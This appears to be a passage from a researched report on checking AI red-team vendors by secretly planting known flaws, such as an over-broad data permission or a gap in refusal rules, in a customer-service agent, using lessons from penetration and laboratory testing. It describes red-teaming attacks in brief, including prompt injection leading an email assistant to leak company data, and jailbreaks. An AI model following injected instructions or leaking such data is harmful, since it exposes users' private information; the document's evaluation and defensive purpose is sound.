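# Secretly planting known flaws to test AI red-team vendors

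## Why buyers of AI red-teaming cannot easily judge what they paid for

AI red-teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses before a hostile or careless user does. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) cites a 2023 US executive order that defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Some companies use their own staff for this work, while others bring in outsiders, as OpenAI has done for its major releases since 2022. A market has grown up for red-team vendors, firms that attack a client's AI system for a fee and report the weaknesses they find.

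The client has to decide how far to trust a red-team report, because a short list of findings may mean that the system is safe or that the vendor searched carelessly. To check, the client can secretly plant a flaw in the system, hire the vendor for what looks like an ordinary job, and see whether the report mentions the flaw. Nearly all the measured evidence on such tests comes from outside AI, mainly from drug-testing and forensic laboratories, journal peer review, environmental auditing and conventional security testing.

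### From scope to report

An engagement is one paid piece of red-team work with an agreed target, scope, duration and report. *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem* (Knowles, Baron and McGarr, 2016) describes three phases of an engagement in penetration testing, the older trade in which a client pays someone to break into its computer systems. First, the vendor asks what the client wants, usually by questionnaire, and writes a scoping proposal, which the two sides negotiate and the client signs. Next, the testers gather information, look for weaknesses and sometimes exploit them. Finally, the vendor delivers a written report and, in most cases, meets the client to go through it. The same outline fits AI red-teaming reasonably well.

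In AI red-teaming, the scope starts from a threat model, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as an account of the system, the weaknesses that matter and the circumstances in which they might appear. One of its examples is an office assistant that can read and send email, and that sends company data out when an attacker hides instructions in a message. Another is a general chatbot that gives ordinary users false legal advice. The threat model sets which attacks are allowed and what counts as a failure. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), written for the vendor Scale AI, advises settling what counts as a failure before testing begins, because the line between helpful and harmful computer code is thin.

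The target may be a bare model, a chatbot built on one, or an agent, meaning a model that can use tools to run code or send messages. Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* describes a client's online pharmacy, where an assistant answers questions about medicines by searching a database of drug fact sheets. For such systems, *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026), by the security firm NVISO, distinguishes security testing, which looks for ways to break in, steal data or misuse the system's access, from content testing, which tries to make the model produce harmful, biased or unwanted text.

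The attacks may come from a vendor's own specialists, a crowd, software or a combination of these. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a public contest with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safety restrictions. Automation is attractive because a model may answer the same question differently each time, which makes testing by hand cumbersome, as NVISO notes. Many of the 23 red-teaming tools and related resources that CSET surveyed use one AI system to attack another. More than half of the tools that ran tests also used AI to judge whether an attack had worked, and none had a built-in process for human scoring, so a buyer may pay for findings that no person has checked.

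The results that buyers receive also vary in detail. The most detailed is a log of every prompt and answer, which lets a buyer reconstruct the search but soon becomes too long to read. The least detailed is a single number, the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that got through. It is easy to compare but leaves out nearly everything about how the testers reached it.

### Two vendors, three flaws each

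Suppose two companies each hire a vendor to attack a customer-service chatbot. The first chatbot has four flaws within the agreed scope, and a thorough search finds three of them. The second has 30, and its vendor spends two days running a stock list of prompts and also finds three. The number of flaws reported is *n* × *p*, where *n* is the number of flaws in the target and *p* is the share that the search finds. That is 4 × 0.75 for the first vendor and 30 × 0.10 for the second. Each buyer sees three reported flaws but knows neither *n* nor *p*, so it can't tell whether its chatbot will go live with one undiscovered flaw or 27.

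The numbers are invented, but real targets do differ this much. Oathout and colleagues ran 1,849 cyber-misuse prompts against a range of models. The leading open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, broke the rules 44% of the time, or about 810 times. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%, or fewer than 19 violations each. A vendor that reports few violations may therefore have done everything right, since the same prompts and effort produce far fewer on some models than on others.

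A long report is no better guide to the quality of the work. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a larger number of findings may be one attack repeated many times. A prompt injection is an instruction inserted into text that the model reads, such as an email or a web page, which the model then follows. A vendor that counts every rewording as a separate finding can produce a long report without searching widely.

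CSET compares red-teaming to a bank hiring a team to break into its vault. If the team fails, the bank has evidence that its security works, but the strength of that evidence depends on how hard the team tried, which the bank's managers did not see. Waiting to see what happens after the AI system launches helps little. A year without incidents may mean only that no capable attacker tried, and when an attack does succeed, the vendor can say that the flaw was out of scope or appeared after a later update.

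### Reputation, certificates and checklists

Buyers of penetration tests have had this problem for much longer. Knowles and colleagues interviewed 54 people, mostly in the UK, who sold tests, bought them or ran the bodies that set standards for them. They found market failures in how tests were bought and how results were reported. One client complained that "you need to be an expert yourself to buy an expert". Clients often could not tell providers apart, even among some that held the main British approvals, CHECK (a government scheme) and CREST (an industry one). Providers said that clients did not understand what they needed and bought mostly on price. Firms also used the term "penetration test" inconsistently. Some sold a lightly reviewed automated scan under that name, and others by default did not exploit the weaknesses they found.

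The reports were just as uneven. Clients' opinions ranged from "very impressed" to "atrocious", and providers were pleased with their own reports but harshly critical of everyone else's. Smaller clients were the most satisfied, while larger ones, which typically had more in-house IT expertise, saw more variation in quality. Small clients may buy simpler tests, but they may also be satisfied partly because they can't judge the quality.

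Most interviewees credited the British certification schemes with making testers more competent and firms more professional. But a buyer wants to know what the team did during the week it paid for, and an examination only measures what a tester can do on the day. Checks on delivered work were limited. The government reviewed CHECK reports for quality, and once a year it asked each firm for the two pieces of work that best showed its technical ability, which are little guide to the firm's ordinary work. Nobody audited CREST reports.

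Some buyers did not want a thorough search, and planted flaws are of no use to such clients. Public bodies that needed a CHECK test to join a shared government network told Knowles and colleagues that their peers deliberately kept the scope narrow because findings brought penalties.

These interviews are a decade old and concern conventional systems in one country, so applying them to AI red-teaming is an inference. The AI market may be harder on buyers. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that the field has no consensus on how the work should be scoped, structured or assessed, and that researchers worry some of it is for show. CSET lists signs that might help in choosing a human tester, such as education, career, research record and standing in the community, but calls them noisy as well as useful.

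The most direct attempt to help buyers of AI red-teaming came from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes free guidance on software security. On 4 February 2026 OWASP (2026) released its *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling*. It separates simple systems, such as chatbots and assistants that look things up in company documents, from advanced ones, such as agents that call tools or work in groups. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* gives the fullest account of what OWASP tells buyers to look for. Good signs include:

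- attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation and that somebody else can reproduce
- custom tests that turn up something new
- human verification of the most serious findings
- reports that connect each technical failure to its effect on the business.

Bad signs include presenting stock jailbreak collections as the vendor's own work, promising one-click testing or complete coverage, and testing only a model's text when it can also take actions. OWASP also wants metrics that the buyer can trace, logs that can be used to replay the attack, and clear answers about who will see the buyer's data.

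The testing firm usd, in its review *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”* (2026), calls the guidance solid but objects that it divides systems too coarsely into simple and advanced and gives automated tools too much prominence. The firm sells testing by human experts, so it has an interest in the second objection.

A buyer who follows the OWASP criteria will probably avoid the worst vendors. But the criteria mostly concern how a vendor works and how well it documents its findings, so a buyer can go through all of them without learning what share of the flaws the vendor missed. Even a jailbreak success rate depends on both the system's weakness and the attacker's skill. The logs come closest to showing what was missed, since they record which lines of attack the testers tried, but reading them properly takes the expertise the buyer was paying for.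 Neither OWASP's summary nor the accounts by Help Net Security and usd mention planting known flaws as a way to check a vendor.

### Planting a flaw whose answer the buyer knows

A planted flaw is a weakness that the buyer deliberately puts into the target and records before the test. For example, a company might add a line to its chatbot's hidden instructions that makes it give discount codes to anyone who claims to be on the staff. If the company plants five such flaws and the vendor reports four, the find rate, or the share of planted flaws that the vendor reports, is 80%. This gives the buyer a first estimate of the vendor's chance of finding a natural flaw. The estimate's accuracy depends on how many flaws the buyer plants and how closely they resemble natural ones.

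The result of a test also depends on whether the vendor knows about it. In a declared test, the vendor knows it is being tested, even if it does not know the answers. The payment-card industry has used such a test for years. According to Knowles and colleagues, a firm that wants approval to scan merchants' systems must first carry out a simulated assessment on infrastructure belonging to the industry's standards council, and must recertify every year. The firm can put its best people on that assessment. In a covert test, the buyer presents the test as ordinary paid work, so the vendor's usual staff do it in their usual way. An announced programme falls between the two. The vendor agrees that some engagements may contain planted flaws, and the buyer does not say which.

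Secretly planting known flaws has precedents in mystery shopping and blind laboratory testing. In mystery shopping, a business pays someone to pose as an ordinary customer and report how the staff behave. In blind laboratory testing, a quality manager slips a prepared sample with known content into the routine workload, and the analysts handle it like any other.

### Outside auditors by the end of 2026

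The question has become more urgent because AI companies are about to rely more on outside checkers. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had each agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026, carried by the Jerusalem Post). The companies also agreed to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. Stan points out that the pledges are voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish (*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

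The White House statement refers to auditors, who may work from documents and interviews without ever attacking a model, so the deadline does not by itself create six red-team engagements. The buyer's problem is much the same, though, and the public will now share it, because people will hear that an outsider has looked but have no way to tell how hard. The companies will also choose and pay these outsiders. *FLARE-AI* (2026) classifies contracted evaluation as second-party work, which is less independent than evaluation by people with no such tie. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a ladder of assurance levels for audits of leading AI companies, and one level assumes, among other things, that at least one auditor is honest and competent. A covert test is one way to check the competence part of that assumption.

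It is unclear whether anyone has tested an AI red-team vendor by secretly planting flaws. Brief searches of the web, the news and research preprints in December 2026 found no published case, but unpublished tests may well exist, since a company whose vendor missed the planted flaws might prefer to change vendors quietly. The nearest published case is in *Penetration Testing and Low-Cost Freelancing*, where five of seven well-reviewed freelance testers missed both flaws their client had planted in an ordinary web login form.

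## How a covert test runs, from choosing the flaw to telling the vendor

### Seven freelancers and one login form

*Penetration Testing and Low-Cost Freelancing* hired seven freelancers from an online marketplace, for between $20 and $400 each, to see how much their reports would vary. The cover story was that the buyer's group needed the login form tested before using it in production.

Either of the two planted flaws let an outsider past the login. In the first, the server answered every login attempt, even a failed one, with an instruction to store a cookie, the small piece of data by which a website recognises someone who has logged in. The buyer had misspelt the instruction, so browsers ignored it, but a tester who read the server's reply could store the cookie by hand and become an administrator. The second flaw was a password that the buyer had written into the code in scrambled form.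 It looked like SQL injection, a well-known weakness in which a form passes an attacker's typing to the database as a command, because the password was a string that testers commonly type to check for that weakness. A tester could get in by trying the string, but had to unscramble the code to learn why it worked. The buyer thought neither flaw was hard to find, though automated tools alone would miss both.

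The $400 tester reported the cookie flaw but missed the password in the code. The $40 tester got in through the password flaw but reported it as SQL injection. The other five, who charged $20, $30, $35, $50 and $100, found neither flaw. With seven testers and two flaws, there were 14 possible finds, and the testers made 2 of them, or 14%. The rate drops to 7% if a find counts only when the tester also identifies the cause correctly. The cause matters because the usual fix for SQL injection would have left the password in the code.

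Little of this carries over to professional red-team vendors. The buyer says a penetration test typically costs from $1,000 to more than $100,000, and $20 doesn't buy many hours of work. The tester who found the cookie flaw charged the most and also had no report to write, because the buyer had waived it to leave more time for testing. Seven people are too few to separate the effects of price, skill and time. The buyer also didn't give the same people a declared test, so the results don't show how they would have done had they known about the check. The target was also contrived, because its replies contained a scrambled database query.

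Two extra traps made the result harder to interpret. One was a honeypot, a decoy server that records what intruders do. The $20 and $30 testers took it for a real machine, and the $20 tester reported getting in as a serious flaw. The buyer treated this as a blunder, but a real client would want to know about a server that let a stranger in. The other trap was a malicious script among the server's replies, disguised as a tool for unscrambling the query. The $50 tester ran it, despite describing in the report a check of the script for security problems. The script tested the freelancers' caution rather than their skill at finding flaws, and it made a stranger's computer download and run an unknown program. A buyer of AI red-teaming has no reason to copy this trap.

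The experiment does show that a covert test can be quick and cheap. The seven fees came to $675, and the reports arrived within days. But the buyer doesn't mention having an independent tester try the flaws first or writing a marking scheme in advance. Without these steps, it is hard to tell whether a vendor missed a flaw because it searched carelessly or because the test was unfair. *Double Blind System Testing* (2019), from the Australia New Zealand Policing Advisory Agency, sets out a more careful procedure for blind tests of forensic laboratories. The agency offered it as a proposal to be revised after pilot tests. It covers evidence such as fingerprints and illegal drugs, so it applies to AI red-teaming only by analogy.

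### Choosing a flaw that a competent tester could reach

Suppose a retailer of household appliances has a customer-service agent that answers product questions and looks up orders. It hires a vendor for 60 hours of testing over two weeks. (The example and its numbers are invented.) The agreed scope covers six areas, including whether customers can get at other people's data and whether the agent gives dangerous advice. The retailer plants one flaw in each of these two areas:

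- **An excessive data permission.** The agent should be able to read only the orders of the customer it is talking to. The retailer lets it read everyone's.
- **A gap in the refusal rules.** The agent must refuse to explain how to bypass an appliance's safety features. The retailer rewrites the rule so that it omits one model of heater.

Both flaws must be within the scope, since a vendor isn't at fault for ignoring something it was not hired to examine. They also test different things, because a tester who asks about other people's orders will probably find the permission flaw but would have to work through the product range to find the heater gap.

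Ka-Ping Yee and David Wagner made a similar choice when they asked reviewers to find a bug in Pvote, a voting program. Wagner explains in Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013) that they deliberately picked one that would survive the routine pre-election check, in which officials cast sample ballots and compare the count. The test was declared, and the reviewers knew which 100 lines of code to search. The equivalent for an AI system is a flaw that a stock list of prompts won't trigger.

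The buyer also has to make sure that the flaw isn't too hard to find. ANZPAA wants at least some difficult items in a testing programme but advises laboratories to start with simple ones, and to have qualified examiners try the items beforehand where possible. The retailer asks an experienced tester who does not know the answers to attack the altered agent. This tester finds the permission after 4 hours and the heater gap after 14. A vendor that divides its 60 hours evenly among the six areas would spend only 10 on each, which is too few to find the heater gap. The retailer widens the gap to cover every heater it sells and tries again with a second tester, because the first now knows where to look. The second tester finds it in 6 hours. Two testers give only a rough guide to difficulty, but without them the retailer might blame a vendor for missing something that few testers could have found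 in time.

Because a language model's answers vary, the buyer also has to check how often the flaw appears. The retailer asks the altered agent the forbidden heater question 20 times, and the agent answers 14 times and refuses 6 times. A tester who asks once has a 30% chance of getting a refusal and concluding that the rule works. If the attempts are independent, a tester who asks three times has only a 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% chance of getting three refusals. If the flaw appeared in only one attempt out of 20, the test result would depend mostly on luck.

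A buyer can make a planted flaw realistic by basing it on one from its own past. ANZPAA suggests that the most efficient way to build a fake case is to copy an old real one and change the details. The retailer could bring back a flaw it fixed a year ago, as long as the vendor did not help find it.

### Writing down the answer first

Before planting anything, the retailer writes a note that records the exact change, the version of the system, how to reproduce the flaw and how often it appears. The note also defines what will count as finding the flaw. ANZPAA recommends writing a detailed marking scheme before each test to reduce bias. As the case of the $40 freelancer shows, a buyer who decides afterwards whether a misdiagnosed flaw counts can make the vendor look better or worse.

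Testers can make a similar mistake with AI systems. A tester might see the agent give out a stranger's address and report that the model had made it up, when the agent had read it from the order database. The retailer decides in advance to count such a report as half a find, because the vendor would have noticed the symptom but sent the engineers looking for the wrong cause.

The retailer dates the note and gives it to an outside lawyer in a sealed envelope. In a later dispute, the retailer can prove that it neither invented the flaw after reading the report nor quietly dropped one that the vendor had found. The note also records exactly what the engineers need to undo.

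### Four places to put the flaw

The retailer can build a fake product for the test, as the freelancers' client did. It can also alter a copy of its real agent, or the live agent that customers use. Or it can plant nothing and not tell the vendor about a real weakness it already knows about, called a withheld known flaw.

| Form | Realism | Risk to users | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented target | Lowest, because the product has no history or real purpose | None, if it stands apart from real systems | Greatest, because the whole job is a pretence |
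| Flaw planted in a copy | High, apart from real customers and live data | Low, if the copy holds invented data and can't act on the outside world | The vendor believes that the copy matches the real system |
| Flaw planted in a live system | Highest | High | The vendor, the users and most staff don't know about the change |
| Withheld known flaw | High, because the flaw arose naturally | Depends on whether the flaw stays open to the public | Least, because the buyer keeps silent but fakes nothing |

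A copy of the live agent is usually the best target. The retailer can give it the same model and instructions, load it with invented customer records, and connect it to a dummy payment service that issues no real refunds. Everything except the two planted flaws matches the real agent, so most of what the vendor finds will be useful. If the retailer invented a target instead, it would be paying to test something it will never use.

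The vendor must not be able to find the flaw simply by comparing versions. When Wagner published the altered Pvote code for others to try, he removed the original code from the document arguing that the program was secure, because anyone who compared the two would have found the bug at once. A vendor that has worked for the retailer before may still have an older copy of the agent's instructions. The buyer also has to look for subtler signs that give a planted target away.

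Harihareswara describes a test with real flaws at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. When the foundation was hiring its first security engineer, Tim Starling, who did its security reviews at the time, took a little-known web application from a Brazilian file-sharing site, translated its comments and audited it himself. He found twelve vulnerabilities and asked each candidate to find as many as possible. The successful candidate found thirteen, although Starling later said that he couldn't confirm either number. The candidates knew it was a test, but any test that uses withheld flaws has the same limit. The examiner knows only the flaws that an earlier search found, so a vendor that searches the same way will look better than it is.

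Withholding a flaw also tempts the buyer to leave it unfixed while the test runs. UK financial regulators address this in CBEST, a scheme under which banks and other financial firms hire outsiders to attack their live systems. The scheme's guide, the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, lets a bank immediately fix a serious weakness it learns of during the preparations, and the testers can then simulate that weakness during the attack. The retailer could similarly repair its live agent and leave the flaw only in the copy the vendor tests.

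### Containing a flaw in a live system

Anyone who uses a live system could exploit a flaw planted in it. Threatpost's *How Facebook Prepared to Be Hacked* describes a 2012 drill in which Facebook's security team accepted that risk. The team recruited one engineer as an accomplice, broke into that engineer's computer with a real attack, and put a backdoor (a hidden way in) in the live site's code. "That affects a billion users," said McGeehan, whose team ran the drill. The drill was for the company's own defenders, so it shows that a large company was willing to plant a live flaw, but not how hired testers would have responded to one.

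If the retailer gave its live agent the excessive permission, any customer who asked the right question could read a stranger's address, and removing the permission later would not undo the disclosure. The heater gap could injure someone. A planted flaw can also combine with a natural one that nobody has found. For instance, if an attacker could already trick the agent into sending emails, the extra permission would let the attacker extract customer data in bulk.

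To contain a live flaw, the buyer needs at least these safeguards:

- The permission opens only invented customer records, so that an outsider who finds it learns nothing about anybody.
- The heater gap exists only for the accounts that the vendor uses, because there is no harmless way to expose real customers to it.
- An alarm goes off if any other account reaches either flaw, and someone with the power to stop the test is always on call.
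- The change reverses itself on a fixed date, even if everyone forgets about it.
- The engineers rehearse the removal before they plant anything.

CBEST, which also works on live systems, lets the people in charge order a halt at any time if they fear damage or disruption.

These safeguards, though, remove much of the live system's advantage over a copy. If only the vendor's accounts can reach the flaw and the data behind it is invented, a live test adds little beyond real traffic and real connections to other systems. Planting a flaw in the live system makes sense only when the buyer needs those connections, for example to learn whether testers notice a fault in how the agent works with the company's payment system. Even then, a buyer that can't keep the flaw away from real customers should use a copy.

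### Who is allowed to know

CBEST also offers a model for keeping a test secret. The Bank of England requires each firm to form a control group, whose members are the only staff who know about the test. The group usually includes just one expert for each system under attack, and its co-ordinator needs the regulator's approval to add or remove anyone. Members come from the top of the chain that handles security incidents, so an alarm raised by staff who don't know about the test should reach someone who can tell it from a real attack. The guide recommends a project code name unrelated to the firm's own. If the group suspects a leak, it must tell the regulator immediately. Some assessments of the firm's security staff take place only after the attack is over, because the questions would make them suspicious.

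CBEST shows how to restrict knowledge of a test inside a company, but it offers no evidence on how well a company can keep a secret from the people it has hired. In CBEST, the test is hidden from the defenders, while the testers know everything and usually update the control group every week. In a covert test of a vendor, the client has to keep the secret from the testers, who ask it questions throughout the job. The secret only has to last two weeks, which should make it easier to keep than in a CBEST project, which lasts 9 to 12 months on average.

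The retailer's group starts with three members: the head of security, who can stop the test, the engineer who makes and reverses the changes, and the outside lawyer who holds the note. Whether to include the project manager who deals with the vendor is less clear. A manager who doesn't know about the test can't reveal it, but if the vendor asks on the third day whether the agent is supposed to see everyone's orders, that manager may pass the question to the engineers, who will remove the permission before the vendor has finished investigating. ANZPAA would include the manager. In its procedure, the police officer who hands over the fake evidence knows that it is a test, has answers ready for likely questions, and refers unexpected ones to the organisers.

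ANZPAA also prefers outsiders to run the test, since this makes it more independent and less likely to leak, although it costs more. It warns against letting a laboratory team test itself. Similarly, the retailer's manager who chose the vendor shouldn't mark the result, because a poor result would reflect on that manager too.

### Two weeks of ordinary work

The retailer then runs the engagement like any other, with its normal contract process and the usual access and documents for the vendor, and doesn't hint at where to look. The project manager still needs a rule for answering questions that touch on the planted flaws. Yee and Wagner warned their Pvote reviewers that they might lie to them, but promised truthful answers to any factual question the reviewers could check mechanically or against an independent source. The retailer can be stricter and never lie about the flaws. If the vendor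 asks whether the agent is meant to see everyone's orders, the manager can truthfully say no and ask the vendor to include the finding in the report.

Someone also has to check that the flaws are still there. ANZPAA mentions earlier international trials in which laboratories stopped work on a test case because they lacked reference samples, and the organisers didn't know. An AI engagement can also fail without anyone noticing. The company that supplies the underlying model may update it, and the new version may refuse the heater question despite the gap in the rules. Or an engineer outside the group may spot the extra permission and remove it. The retailer therefore fixes the model version for the two weeks if it can, and tries both flaws every morning from its own account. If one disappears on the fifth day, the retailer must record this in the note and can't judge the vendor as if the flaw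 had been there for all ten working days.

A vendor may also report a planted flaw as urgent before the engagement ends. The retailer should then count the flaw as found and treat it like any other urgent finding, which probably means fixing it at once. If the retailer asked the vendor to leave a serious flaw alone, the vendor would soon guess that it was planted.

### Comparing the report with the note

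The vendor's final report lists nine findings. One is the heater gap, with the right cause and a sensible repair, but none mentions the data permission. The find rate is one out of two, which is too little evidence to judge the vendor on, but the retailer can use the logs to see how the vendor missed the permission.

The retailer runs the target, so it has its own record of every question and answer. Suppose the logs show that on the fourth day a tester asked about a delivery and the agent gave a different customer's name and town. The tester changed the subject and never came back to it. The vendor's search had reached the flaw, but the finding never made it into the report. Perhaps the tester thought the model had made the name up, or an editor cut the finding because nobody had reproduced it. The tester may even have guessed that the retailer had planted it. If the logs instead showed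 no questions about orders, the vendor would have left out part of the agreed scope. It would then need a better test plan, whereas a vendor whose testers see a flaw and drop it needs more careful internal review.

The retailer can't always tell from the logs why a tester moved on, so it may also want the vendor's working notes. ANZPAA points out that an examiner who gets an unusual request for case notes will know the case was a test, and it wants safeguards to stop anyone adding details to the file before handing it over. The retailer can avoid this problem by having every vendor routinely deliver its working notes, whether or not there is a planted flaw.

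The other eight findings are natural flaws, and the retailer should repair them as it would after any engagement. They also count in the vendor's favour, because a grader who looks only at the planted flaws might mark down a team that spent its time on something more serious.

### Telling the vendor and removing the flaws

The retailer tells the vendor about the planted flaw after receiving the final report and saving the logs, so that neither can change. The lawyer opens the note in front of both sides, and the retailer shows where the logs and the report differ. The vendor can then object, for example by showing that one of its testers mentioned the permission in a phone call that the project manager forgot, or that the scope document was ambiguous about order data. Such objections can change the mark, so the retailer should hear them before deciding whether to hire the vendor again.

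ANZPAA advises those giving feedback to focus more on how the whole laboratory worked than on any one person, and to state plainly what the examiners got right. The retailer can do both by telling the vendor that its team found the heater gap and diagnosed it correctly, but saw the data permission at work and didn't report it. The retailer doesn't need to ask which tester was working at the time.

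The retailer can remove the flaws from a copy before or after this meeting, but it must remove them from a live system beforehand, because each extra person who hears about an open flaw adds to the risk. The engineer reverses the changes listed in the note and compares the agent's settings with a version saved before the test. If the retailer had trained the flaw into the model itself, it couldn't just delete a line and would have to discard the altered model and restore the original.

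The retailer then tests the repair, which takes more than a few refusals to confirm. If the agent still answered the heater question 5% of the time, the probability that it would refuse 20 times in a row is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. The retailer would need about 60 attempts to bring that probability below 5%. It also has to find everywhere else the flaw may have reached, such as backups or a new agent that another team built from the altered instructions. ANZPAA has the same concern about fake cases in police databases, and lists purging them among the final tasks.

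The Linux project learned how laborious this can be without a record that others trust. Researchers at the University of Minnesota had deliberately submitted faulty changes to the kernel, the core of the operating system, for a paper on what they called "hypocrite commits". *The TAB report on the UMN affair* describes how the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board and its helpers reviewed all the researchers' known earlier kernel contributions. None of the deliberately faulty code had reached the main version of Linux, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*, but the developers could establish that only by checking. Even then, the board had missed an email address from which a visiting student had sent four more changes. The researchers pointed this out, and apologised for the extra work, in the University of Minnesota's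 *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021). By then the kernel developers had little reason to take the researchers' word for what they had planted, which is why a buyer should leave its own note with someone outside the company.

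## How much declared tests overstate routine performance

Much of the work in a covert test goes into keeping it secret. If vendors worked the same way whether or not they knew about the test, buyers could avoid that work by using declared tests.

The declared-test gap measures how much knowing about a test changes a vendor's find rate. It is the find rate in declared tests minus the find rate in covert tests of equal difficulty. If a vendor finds 9 out of 10 planted flaws when it knows about the test, and 6 out of 10 equally difficult ones when it doesn't, its gap is 90% − 60% = 30 percentage points.

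Medical laboratories have compared declared and undeclared tests, which they call open and blind proficiency tests, since the 1970s. The gap was 40 points or more in some comparisons and almost zero in others. The reasons for this variation matter more to a buyer of AI red-teaming than any single figure.

### What laboratories do differently when they know

A declared test gives those being tested time to prepare. In a typical chemistry test, the laboratory learns in advance which substance it will have to measure. Its chemists can then tune and clean their instruments, mix fresh reference solutions and take special care over the glassware, as Tkachenko, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process*. Most of the team works at the US Food and Drug Administration, which relies on outside veterinary laboratories and tests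 them regularly.

To remove this advantage, the organisers gave 14 laboratories a description of dying calves, an image of brain tissue and some samples, and left them to decide what to test for. Thirteen correctly diagnosed lead poisoning. The other had subcontracted the lead measurement, and the subcontractor reported 0.24 micrograms per gram in a liver sample to which the organisers had added 16 micrograms per gram. The laboratories still knew it was a test, so they could take extra care. A buyer of AI red-teaming can similarly declare a test without saying which area of the scope contains a flaw.

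Extra care can mean giving the job to the best analyst, or running a sample several times when a patient's sample would be run once. Cembrowski and Vanderlinde surveyed laboratories in Pennsylvania in 1988 and documented special treatment of declared samples. In 1985, Boone, Hearn and Lewis found that doctors' office laboratories in one small area had evidently colluded on their answers. Laboratories can only do that if they know which samples belong to the test. Two red-team vendors attacking the same declared target could share their findings in the same way.

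Part of the gap may come from what the client ordered rather than from carelessness. A client who orders a urine drug screen without naming a method may get a cheap one that misses low concentrations, while the same laboratory uses a more sensitive method on a declared sample. Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988), in *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, suspected this after sending declared and covert samples to 50 commercial laboratories. Likewise, an AI vendor might assign a specialist in long, multi-turn attacks to a declared test and run a stock list of prompts on a cheap routine order. A buyer who wants to measure the vendor's diligence has to match the two orders in price, hours and scope.

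### When the declared test is simply easier

The gap is defined for samples of equal difficulty, and many comparisons don't meet that condition. Reilly (1999), in *Evaluation of mycology laboratory proficiency testing*, compared how well laboratories in New York State identified fungi in declared tests and in patients' specimens. The declared results covered 188 laboratories from 1982 to 1994, and the covert results covered 88 of them in 1989 and 1991. Error rates were similar for the very common *Candida albicans*. For other common disease-causing fungi, including two more *Candida* species, the laboratories made significantly more errors in the covert test. But the declared samples were ideal specimens grown under the best conditions, so some of the extra errors probably occurred because the covert specimens were harder to identify.

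Forensic testing shows how much a test's difficulty can affect results. Firearms examiners, who compare marks on bullets to decide whether the same gun fired them, usually make errors on 1% or less of the items in their declared tests. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) reports that the main commercial provider designs the tests to be fairly easy for a competent examiner, and that its president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier.

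In 2023 the same provider issued a harder test. About 280 examiners compared four bullets with a reference gun that had fired none of them. Three bullets came from another gun that was difficult to distinguish from the reference gun, and for these, examiners wrongly declared a match in 161 of 840 answers, or 19%. The fourth came from an obviously different type of gun, and only one examiner wrongly declared a match. The examiners knew they were being tested on all four bullets, so that knowledge can't explain the difference in error rates. A buyer who set an easy declared test and a hard covert one could find a large gap even if the vendor worked identically on both.

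### Typical and maximum performance

Work psychologists explain more generally why people do better in tests by distinguishing maximum performance, which is what people can do, from typical performance, which is what they do from day to day. Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli applied the distinction to jobs in 1988, using samples of 635 and 735 supermarket cashiers. They compared the cashiers' speed and accuracy on ordinary shifts with their results on a short test in which they tried to do their best. The two sets of scores were only weakly related, so the test would have been a poor guide to which cashiers were fast on an ordinary day.

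Their model has three conditions for maximum performance: people know they are being evaluated, they accept an instruction to do their best, and the task is short enough for them to keep their full attention on it. A declared test of a red-team vendor meets the first two. It meets the third only if it is short, because testers would struggle to keep up a special effort through a two-week engagement. A one-day trial before the contract is therefore likely to overstate a vendor's routine performance more than a declared test of normal length would.

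Klehe and Anderson, in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, measured the change in effort directly. They asked students to look up computer equipment prices on two retailers' websites for 90 minutes, and analysed the results of 138 students. The work was tedious, and the students sat alone at computers with games and unrestricted internet access. After about 45 minutes, the experimenter came in and watched for five minutes. If students asked why, the experimenter said it was only to check how they were doing. Software recorded the students' activity throughout.

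| | Before | While watched | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prices per minute | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Share of time spent on the task | 70% | 82% | 59% |
| Task-related clicks per minute | 9.54 | 10.63 | 7.87 |
| Efficiency of search strategy (higher is better) | 1.29 | 1.20 | 1.37 |

The students found prices 34% faster while watched than they had before, and 24% faster than they did afterwards. They did this by working harder, since their search strategy was no better than before and significantly worse than it became later. Their knowledge also mattered more while they were watched. Scores on a knowledge test correlated at 0.50 with watched performance but at only 0.33 and 0.25 with unwatched performance, where 1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none. A declared test may therefore measure a vendor's expertise well but be a poor guide to how much of that expertise the client usually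 gets.

The effect won't be the same size in red-teaming. The participants were students with little at stake, in a job that eight people quit because they found it too boring, too strenuous or both. Professional testers have a reputation to protect, and many presumably enjoy breaking into things. They also know the client will read their report, so even their routine work is partly observed. But the ranking problem extends beyond cashiers. Across later studies, typical and maximum performance correlate at about 0.42, so one accounts for only about 18% of the variation in the other (0.42²). A buyer who hires whichever vendor did best in a declared test may not get the one that works best on ordinary jobs.

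### Drug laboratories in the 1970s

The largest gaps come from the early years of urine drug testing. The US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) added commonly abused drugs to drug-free urine and had the samples sent to laboratories as if they came from patients. The CDC also ran declared tests by post, so researchers could compare the two.

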